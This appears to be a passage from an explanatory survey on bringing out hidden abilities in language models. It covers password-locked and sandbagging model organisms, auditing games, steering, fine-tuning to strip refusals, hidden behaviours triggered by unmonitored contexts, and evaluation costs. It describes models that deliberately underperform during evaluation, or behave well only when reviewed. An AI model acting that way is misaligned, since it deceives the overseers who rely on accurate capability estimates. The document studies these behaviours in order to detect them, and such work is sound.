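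Training on one group of problems also improved performance on others. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, a single level of difficulty or a single group of MMLU subjects. In mathematics, performance on the other groups recovered fully. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject but was usually as good as after training on all subjects. A model locked on both programming and mathematics could recover on both after training on one. This happened even when each group had its own password, although those locks were less effective to begin with.

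These results seem to conflict with the popular claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) attributes the claim to a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues and notes that the supporting experiments used very different conditions. Chu and colleagues, for example, trained without long written reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning generalises at least as well as reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable. In any case, a locked model already has the general skill, so the demonstrations only have to stop it from giving the weak answers.

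### Poor demonstrators and poor starting points

Good demonstrations may not exist if the model is better at the task than anyone who could write them. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by taking demonstrations from Llama 7B, an early Meta model that often got the answers wrong. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B, probably because they could not copy all of its errors. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. The researchers note that this result weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to bring out dangerous abilities.

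Reinforcement learning doesn't need a good demonstrator, as long as somebody can recognise a good answer. One method Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems once each, and they trained it on the 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation. It did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which almost never solves a competition problem.

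If the locked model gets 5 per cent of problems right, a round of 640 will contain about 32 right answers, half of the 64 that the software keeps. If it gets 0.1 per cent right, a round will contain fewer than one right answer on average, and the software will fill the remaining places with wrong answers. If it gets one in a million right, all 50 rounds together will have about a 3 per cent chance of producing any right answers.

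The two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. A few demonstrations from a model of middling ability, followed by reinforcement learning, often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations don't have to show the best answer, because they only need to raise $p$ enough for exploration to work.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) found the same difference between the methods in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning failed to recover a strongly locked programming ability, but supervised fine-tuning on selected answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B recovered it. A weak demonstrator may therefore be good enough if somebody can pick out its better answers.

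### A harder lock

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a kind that is harder to unlock, which they made with circuit-breaking. This technique trains a model to divert its internal activity away from the path that leads to a good answer when the password is missing.

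Prompting recovered multiple-choice performance in both kinds of model, but steering did not. In code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the model that was harder to unlock. Combining techniques seemed to work better than using one alone. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

The success of prompting reflects the weakness of the locks as much as the quality of the prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their models were a poor test of prompting because they had made no special effort to protect the models against it. A prompt that defeats such a lock might not reveal an ability that is hidden more thoroughly.

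The result on steering depended on the type of steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the test with a different method. Ordinary steering adds a vector to the model's activity $h$. Their method measures how far $h$ points in a direction $v$ of length 1, and replaces that value with a target $t^*$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^*v$$

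The target is the value the model has when it performs well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the value at one point was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy on new questions stayed low until the value had moved about 61 per cent of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to 0 recovered only 26 per cent of the accuracy gap. An evaluator who moved the value only slightly in the right direction would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that steering doesn't work.

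On multiple-choice questions, the method matched fine-tuning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovering 94 to 101 per cent of the gap. It recovered 99 and 94 per cent in two of the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and 44 per cent in a third. It failed on circuit-broken models. In code generation, it worked on specialised programming models but was unreliable on Qwen3-4B, a general model.

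The comparison with fine-tuning is less even than these figures suggest, because the target value came from running the model with the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Le and colleagues mention that the target could also come from a few examples of honest performance. But the right direction $v$ depended on whether a prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the model to underperform, so an evaluator who didn't know the cause could not reuse a direction found in a different kind of model.

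Steering also requires access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes steering methods but acknowledges that supervised fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

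### Locks on a larger model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested fine-tuning on locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model about ten times as large as those in the original study. The locked models stood in for models that sandbag, or conceal an ability during an evaluation. The researchers came from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One group prepared five models, two of them locked, and another had to identify the locked ones.

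Prompting was a poor guide to what the locked models could do. One of them, Cedar, gained less from different prompts than two ordinary models did. Fine-tuning Cedar on one successful demonstration of a task, usually over many passes, raised its score on that task above its score with the password. The group chose the pass with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, so the reported scores are probably a little too high, for the same reason that the winning prompt's score in a prompt search is too high.

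The second locked model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The password raised its score on them by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. That is a recovery of about 270 per cent, so the training did more than undo the lock. The score with the password is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what fine-tuning can reach.

Cedar was locked on a wide range of tasks, and training it on nearly any one of them helped with the others. By contrast, training Oak on a demonstration from a set of reasoning questions raised its score on those questions by 7 points but did not improve its score on the hacking challenges.

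This limits what one can conclude from the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found. Their models had learned to give weak answers on all the groups of problems, so learning to answer well on one group probably weakened a single habit that affected them all. Oak was not hiding its ability on the reasoning questions, so training it to do better on them did not push it to change its behaviour elsewhere. An evaluator who has to train a model on a harmless task instead of the dangerous one could miss an ability hidden as selectively as Oak's.

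Some ordinary models also improved after training on one demonstration. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so a large gain does not prove that a model was locked. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do has little need to know whether a lock or poor prompts caused the low score.

A demonstration can also give the model the answer. In noughts and crosses, one example raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent because the computer opponent always responded in the same way. A model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen, so these high scores are weak evidence of skill.

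### Do natural gaps behave like locks?

A locked model follows a simple, recently trained rule, which more training may easily undo. In two of their four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on a few of the weak policy's own answers slightly raised the score. This suggests that almost any further training can disturb a fragile lock, though the effect was too small to explain the main results.

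They also tested whether a lock is harder to remove when the model has it from the start. They trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Some learned the task before receiving the lock, while others were trained with the lock from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, but that was still a small number.

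Le and colleagues locked a model without a password, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested that the model was being evaluated. They varied the wording of this cue so that the model could not rely on a fixed phrase. The model scored 85 per cent without the cue and 4 per cent with it, and their steering method recovered about 99 per cent of the gap. This makes it less likely that only password-locked models are easy to unlock, although the model was small and the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately.

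Neither test removes a more basic difference between locked models and ordinary ones. A locked model's strong policy was recently trained on the exact task being tested, so it is easy to bring out. An ability that a model picked up from scattered texts and has never used in this form may need many more demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this, and consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate underperformance. Their experiments give good reason to expect fine-tuning to undo a trained habit of answering badly, but much weaker reason to treat a failed fine-tuning run as proof that a model lacks an ability.

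Taylor and colleagues also describe several practical limits. Demonstrations from one model may disrupt the distinctive way another has learned to reason. For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can produce a demonstration worth copying. Reinforcement learning can help if somebody can judge the results. Otherwise, an evaluator has to rely on transfer from other tasks, which failed with Oak.

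A model that could recognise training might also perform well during it to avoid being changed, then underperform on other tasks. None of the password-locked models do this, because they follow a fixed rule and do not adapt to the evaluator's methods. That may make them easier to unlock than a model that decides when to underperform. But such a model might have to write out its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch.

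The 2026 experiments on fine-tuning and steering used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They do not show whether the same methods would work as well on that year's flagship models, which go through far more post-training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further. If the released version refuses a request, that reveals little about what it could do after more training. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity through fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

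They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, then trained the model further in each field. They kept the resulting models private. They mainly compared them with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

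| Field | Effect of the training | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Substantial gains on many tests | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | Similar or better |
| Cybersecurity | Slight gain, within the margin of error | No better on any test | Not tested |

Removing refusals accounted for part of the gain in biology. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. After training, it scored above the baseline for human experts. In the cybersecurity tests, the released model had never refused. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon, and training on security problems did little to correct them.

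In separate biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field.

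The researchers tried to estimate the model's maximum capability, but the best score from any set of attempts is only a lower bound. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so the true maximum may be higher. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes those models look weaker than they would be if an adversary fine-tuned them, and gpt-oss's contribution look larger. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available is therefore better supported than the claim that it fell short of High.

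Outsiders also cannot fully check the second claim. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, including one to correct a biology test that had overestimated performance. OpenAI did not publish its criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

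METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its statement before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI ran this test voluntarily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should treat worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before releasing a model's weights, and should also consider the other changes people can make to a downloaded model, such as steering it or merging it with another.

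## Telling a revealed ability from a newly taught one

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Suppose two models each solve 5 per cent of a set of chemistry problems before fine-tuning and 60 per cent after. One had learned the chemistry from its original training text but didn't give its answers in the required form. The other learned it from the fine-tuning examples. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from their scores alone.

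Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this distinction matters for safety. If a dangerous ability is latent, someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, that person has to supply much more information, which is a more predictable obstacle.

Password-locked models show that a latent ability can exist, but researchers hid that ability on purpose. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes one that arose in ordinary training. The researchers trained a small image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which were not in the training data. At one stage of training, they could get small blue circles by changing the model's internal activity, although the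 request alone still produced the wrong kind of circle and worked only later. The experiment shows that such a stage is possible, but because it used simple shapes, it doesn't show that the stage is common in language models.

### Counting what a model learns in bits

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. They start from the loss on a single example, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$ to a question $x$:

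$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=-\log_2 P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A right answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to describe, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. The unit comes from data compression, where an ideal code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages.

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have a copy. They both have the original model $\theta_0$ and the same training program, but Bob has only the questions. Alice could send him billions of weights. Instead, she sends the answers one at a time, using the current model's probabilities as the code. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. The whole message costs

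$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

bits, where MDL stands for minimum description length. The index $i-1$ matters, because the program records each loss before the model learns from that example. Bob can then go over the same examples as often as he likes without any further message from Alice.

Some of those bits describe details that no amount of training would make predictable. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model $\theta^*$ would need for $n$ new answers of the same kind. The remainder is the excess description length:

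$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on questions that it did not train on.

Suppose a model trains on four examples, with losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and ends with a test loss of 0.25 bits. Its training losses sum to 5 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.25 leaves 4 bits. Another model needs a hundred examples to reach the same test loss, with an average training loss of 2 bits per example. Its training losses sum to 200 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.25 leaves 175 bits. The first model appears to have had the ability already, while the second appears to have had to learn it.

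The number of examples alone does not explain the gap. If the first model trained on 96 more examples at 0.25 bits each, its sum would rise to 29 bits, but the amount to subtract would rise to 25. The result would still be 4 bits, because the model would learn nothing more from the extra examples.

Memorisation doesn't add to the excess description length. If the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions come from coin tosses, each takes about 1 bit to encode, and each new one still takes 1 bit with the final model. The excess is then about zero, even if the model has memorised every training answer. It would also be about zero if the training failed, so a low value suggests a latent ability only when performance has clearly improved.

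### Why a few bits can be enough

A small amount of information can greatly improve a model's performance if it indicates which of the model's existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires, and the model can then give that kind of answer for every other sum.

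A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most 1 bit on average about the rule behind it, because the average can't exceed the uncertainty in the answer. The claim that it can reveal much more on average is therefore overstated. Suppose eight rules are equally plausible, and one predicts "yes" while the other seven predict "no". A "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the rule, but it comes up only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is about 0.54 bits. The practical point still holds, because even 1 bit can improve every later answer.

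Teaching tends to follow a different pattern. Donoway and colleagues model a task that consists of $K$ separate facts, each of which saves $\Delta$ bits on every later question about it. If each example concerns one fact chosen at random, there are on average $r=n/K$ examples per fact, and the excess description length per example is approximately

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{1-e^{-r}-r\,e^{-r}}{r}$$

With 100 facts worth 5 bits each, the formula gives these values:

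| Training examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 179 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |

When a model is learning new facts, the first ten examples barely lower the test loss, because most test questions still concern facts it has not seen. As the model covers more of the facts, each new example lowers the loss by more, until most examples repeat what it already knows. If the ability is latent, the first examples should help most and later ones progressively less. An evaluator therefore learns more from training on datasets of several sizes than from training on just one.

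### Learning the answer format

The pattern can mislead if the model also has to learn how to set out its answers. Suppose the task requires sentences such as "The answer is 57". The wording takes 10 bits to encode the first time and none afterwards, while the model gets no better at the sums. The excess description length is then 10 bits for any small number of examples, so the value per example falls from 10 bits with one example to 5 with two and 0.5 with twenty. A latent ability would be expected to produce the same pattern, but here the model has learned only the wording.

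Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself, here "57". An evaluator can also teach the format beforehand, for instance with solved examples in the prompt. If accuracy on the sums rises sharply as soon as the model learns the format, it probably had the ability already.

The training settings also affect the measurement. A lower learning rate can keep the loss high for longer during the first pass through the data, which raises the total even if the final model is equally good. Measurements can therefore be meaningfully compared only when they use the same training program. Donoway and colleagues developed the theory for supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work.

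### The experiments

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and a model trained on simple stories. In a control with shuffled answers, the excess description length fell to nearly zero. In another experiment, they taught models a skill such as multiplication before measuring how much information the target task required. Teaching the skill first cut that amount to between a tenth and a hundredth of what it had been, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This experiment is their best evidence because they controlled whether the model already had the skill.

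*Bits That Count* uses the same measure on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When the ability was latent, a few bits, often from one example, were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more bits.

An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited how many of the model's parameters could change instead of measuring bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance difference between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, a hundred parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. A complex skill seems unlikely to fit into that, so most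 of what the model needed must have been in the other weights.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than a hidden ability to reason. Base models often lose marks by continuing the prompt in the wrong way, and changing a few parameters may be enough to correct this. The results show that a small change can have a large effect on the score, but they alone aren't enough to tell better reasoning from better formatting.

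*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. This suggests that only the large model had the ability before training.

But large models may also learn new things from fewer examples. A person who speaks Spanish can learn Portuguese from a short course without having known it beforehand. Training that needs few examples, few bits or few parameters shows that the model was close to having an ability. How close it must be to count as already having the ability is partly a matter of definition. For someone worried about misuse, the closeness matters more than the definition, because it determines how much work remains.

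### Training a small part of the model

An auditor may also want to know whether a model has a hidden tendency, such as inventing results under certain conditions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for this by restricting finetuning so that the behaviour is harder to learn. They expect this training to teach the behaviour only to models that already have the tendency.

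Their larger experiments use LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the behaviour.
2. Choose a fraction $p$ of the adapter's parameters at random and train only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Have another model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
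4. Divide the score by the score after training the whole adapter.

If $e(p)$ is the final score, the result is

$$R(p)=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

A value near 1 means the restricted training worked about as well as full training. This is hard to interpret without a control, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. Kane and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with similar models that lack the tendency, or with the same model and unrelated behaviours.

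Researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with its own bad habit, such as flattery or failing to mention a danger. The habit appeared only when the model was told in its instructions that nobody would review its replies. Ten attacks, including text written as if the model had said it and prompts that gave the model another persona, failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished all five from the controls. The method also worked on seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour and did not show it directly. For a model with a hidden scepticism of AI regulation, for instance, the examples were arguments for releasing new AI systems quickly.

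Kane and colleagues then turned to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose hidden behaviour nobody had deliberately planted. An automated search by other researchers had found prompts that led it to claim it had run code when it had not. The search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. Before fine-tuning, it scored at most 1 out of 100 for each behaviour on Kane and colleagues' test prompts. These are the results of training on 500 examples of each:

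| Behaviour | $R$ at 5% of adapter parameters | Smallest tested fraction at which it clearly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated code execution | 0.64 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) | 5% or less |
| Lashing out in anger | 0.00 | 10%, with $R$ = 0.24 |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15%, with $R$ = 0.11 |

The ranking agrees with the search, but other explanations are possible. Post-training probably discourages angry replies and drug recommendations more than false claims about code, so the first two may be harder to learn. The examples also came from different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 for fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the other two. Training a model without the tendency on the same fabricated-execution examples would help decide between these explanations, but Kane and colleagues did not report such a control for Qwen3.6. The intervals reflect variation among 50 test prompts,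 but not variation from the random choice of parameters.

One test compared Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express distress when it fails at puzzles, with two similar models. Gemma learned to express distress with 15 to 25 per cent of the adapter's parameters, while the other two did not reach their full-training levels at those fractions. In a separate comparison with unrelated behaviours, Gemma had an $R$ of 0.89 for distress at 5 per cent. Its starting score inflates that figure. Gemma scored 15 before any training and 39 after full training, so its $R$ would have been 0.38 with no training. It scored 35 at 5 per cent, so counting only the increase gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or 0.83. The score had also peaked at 61 during full training before falling back, and 35 is only 57 per cent of that peak.

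These experiments measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Qwen3.6 can surely write an angry message if asked, and a low $R$ for anger is no evidence that it can't. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect that behaviour in advance. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and they don't know how often it raises false alarms or misses a real tendency.

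### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often raises reasoning scores sharply. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues questioned whether these gains show that models have discovered new ways to reason, as many people believed. They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, which measures whether any of several attempts succeeds.

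The trained models often did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with many attempts and sometimes overtook them. An invented set of ten problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance per attempt on eight problems | Chance per attempt on the other two | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost 100% |
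| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 72% | 80% |

Training made the model far more reliable on eight of the ten problems, but it no longer solves the other two. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

A base model can succeed at high $k$ by guessing. Answers in the AIME, a maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Success at high $k$ is good evidence of reasoning only if the working is also right, or if the answer is hard to guess, as when a program must pass thorough tests.

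Calling a solution "already in" the base model also requires a limit on the number of attempts. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unrestricted sampling a base model would eventually produce every possible answer of a given length. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises that to one in two, it seems odd to say that training added nothing. That change reduces code length by about 19 bits, compared with about 3 bits for a rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Yue and colleagues' result is convincing for the smaller kind of change, but a study that stops at a few hundred or thousand attempts provides little evidence about the larger kind.

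### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sampled from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text $x$ to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

$$P_\alpha(x)=\frac{P(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}P(x')^\alpha}$$

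This exaggerates the difference between likely and unlikely texts. Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 60 per cent and leads to six equally likely endings, so each complete text has a probability of 10 per cent. Opening B has a probability of 40 per cent and leads to only one ending. At a temperature of 0.25, the model would produce A about 84 per cent of the time. Sampling from the power distribution with $\alpha=4$ would produce B about 98 per cent of the time, because B's complete text is four times as probable as any of A's.

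Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes a draft, rewrites part of it, and keeps or discards the change at random, with odds that favour more probable texts. It repeats this many times without checking whether the answer is right. The final answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

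This is good evidence that the base models could already solve many of the problems they seemed able to solve only after training. Training may still be useful, because the sampling method uses extra computation on every answer, while training uses it once. Two methods with the same average score may also solve different problems.

Several groups have since proposed faster or more accurate versions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares some of them on maths, programming and science questions. It tests small models from 2024 and takes the rival methods' scores from earlier papers. The follow-ups therefore add little evidence about whether the finding holds for larger and newer models.

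### Random rewards and longer training

Another way to test what training adds is to give a model rewards unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some Qwen maths models improved considerably even with random rewards, while models from other families gained little. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the models mathematics. They probably strengthened a habit that happened to help the Qwen models. The result is a reason not to generalise from one model family, but it does not show that correct rewards teach nothing.

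Evidence that training can add new abilities comes mainly from studies that changed how models were trained. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to go beyond the base model, and it attributes the limits of ordinary training to poor exploration on problems the model never solves. A curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, may help if learning to solve easier problems makes a first success on harder ones more likely.

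The paper proposes a reasonable test. If training raises the single-attempt score but not the score at high $k$, it has mainly redistributed probability among solutions the model could already reach. If the trained model solves problems that the base model misses with the same large number of attempts, training has extended what the model can solve. But a base model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all of 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. It could therefore have missed a few of the newly solved problems by chance, and an evaluator should give it more attempts at those before calling the ability new.

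The two positions are compatible if they describe different kinds of training. Short training runs on problems the model sometimes solves seem mostly to help it find its existing solutions more reliably, while longer or better-ordered training can probably expand the range of problems it solves within a practical number of attempts.

By late 2026, the base model had become a less clear starting point. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training includes a reasoning stage. Such a model's success at high $k$ may come from that stage, so the comparison no longer distinguishes between abilities a model picks up from general text and those developers train into it later.

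The same paper shows how much a base model's score depends on how it is tested. On a set of competition maths problems, models generally scored better when given solved examples with longer working, although the effect varied between models. On harder problems, such examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers removed them and gave each model many independent attempts, partly because base models often make formatting errors. With this setup, base models from Qwen and Nvidia occasionally solved difficult problems. A researcher who compared a trained model with a single, poorly prompted attempt from its base model could easily mistake a formatting problem for a missing ability. For most of the strongest commercial models, outsiders cannot compare the two versions at all, because the companies generally do not release the base models.

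## What each method costs, requires and supports

An evaluator who cannot get a model's base version may also lack the money, data, staff or access for other tests.

### The price of running a test

Some of the most detailed cost figures come from tests of agents. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), or just under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down later HAL data by benchmark. The median cost of running one agent through a benchmark ranged from $22 for airline customer service to $276 for web browsing. Seven benchmarks together cost about $800. The most expensive single run, on a set of research questions, GAIA, cost $2,829.

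Many of these figures are probably too high. HAL's software logged some model calls twice, once in an outer program and once in the program inside it, and counted both in the total cost. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that the total was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 logged runs and correct in 46. For example, the leaderboard listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. By 3 November 2026, HAL's maintainers had not recalculated the costs. Ndzomga's data come from the same leaderboard, so 242 runs listed at about $46,000 in total may have cost as little as half that. The error also distorts comparisons of agents' value for money, because it affected only some runs.

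An evaluator can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, which removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and still ranked new agents in nearly the right order. A task that all agents solve, or that none solve, doesn't help rank them. In the statistical model behind the filter, the information from a task that an agent solves with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the agent has an even chance of solving the task and 0.09 when it has a one in ten chance.

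The shorter tests were much worse at predicting actual scores. Even the best selection explained only 65 per cent of the variation in scores on the full test when the scaffold was new, compared with 90 per cent under the easiest conditions. The filter also discards the hardest tasks, where a new ability would show up first, so it is a poor way to shorten a safety test, though a sensible one for a leaderboard.

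A small budget can raise a score considerably. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, to improve an agent built on an open model. They considered more attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, a better scaffold and training on the agent's own successes, all without outside help. The agent's score on a set of security puzzles for high-school students rose by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, so a score of 50, for example, would become more than 70. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the computing would cost $24. By contrast, Epoch AI's attempts to get GPT-6 Astra to solve open Erdős problems cost over $220,000.

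An evaluator can sometimes estimate the effect of a budget without new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes applying a limit of $0.80 per attempt to finished runs and counting any attempt that spent more as a failure. Success on one set of security tasks rose with the budget, by amounts that varied between models. On a set of defensive tasks, a larger budget made no meaningful difference. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on the first set, but its original runs had a low limit, so they included little spending above $0.80 to exclude.

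### The methods side by side

Published figures for staff time are scarce, so apart from Kapoor and colleagues' person-week, the entries for it below are rough estimates.

| Method | Computing cost | Data | Staff time | Access | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Low: one reply per question | Questions with known answers | Low | Chat window | A refusal or misread question looks like inability |
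| Prompt search | 1,839 to 7,051 trial runs per task for GEPA | Development questions and separate held-out ones | Moderate | Automated access; weights for soft prompts | The winning prompt may be lucky or contain the answer |
| Probability readings | Low: one pass per text | Closely matched texts | Moderate, mostly to design the texts | Token probabilities | Length, word frequency and nearby wording also change the result |
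| Probes | Low for the probe, higher for collecting answers | About 2,000 training questions for Gekhman and colleagues | High | Internal activity | The probe may learn the task or find information the model never uses |
| Scaffolds | Median of $22 to $276 per benchmark in Ndzomga's data | Tasks with a working environment and a grader | Up to a person-week to set up one benchmark before HAL, according to Kapoor and colleagues | Automated access and control of the budget | The scaffold may do the work, or its faults may look like the model's |
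| Fine-tuning | Eight processor-hours in Wei and colleagues' tests, which included self-training | Often one to a few hundred demonstrations for locked models | Moderate to high | Weights, or training run by the developer | Training may teach the ability it seems to reveal |

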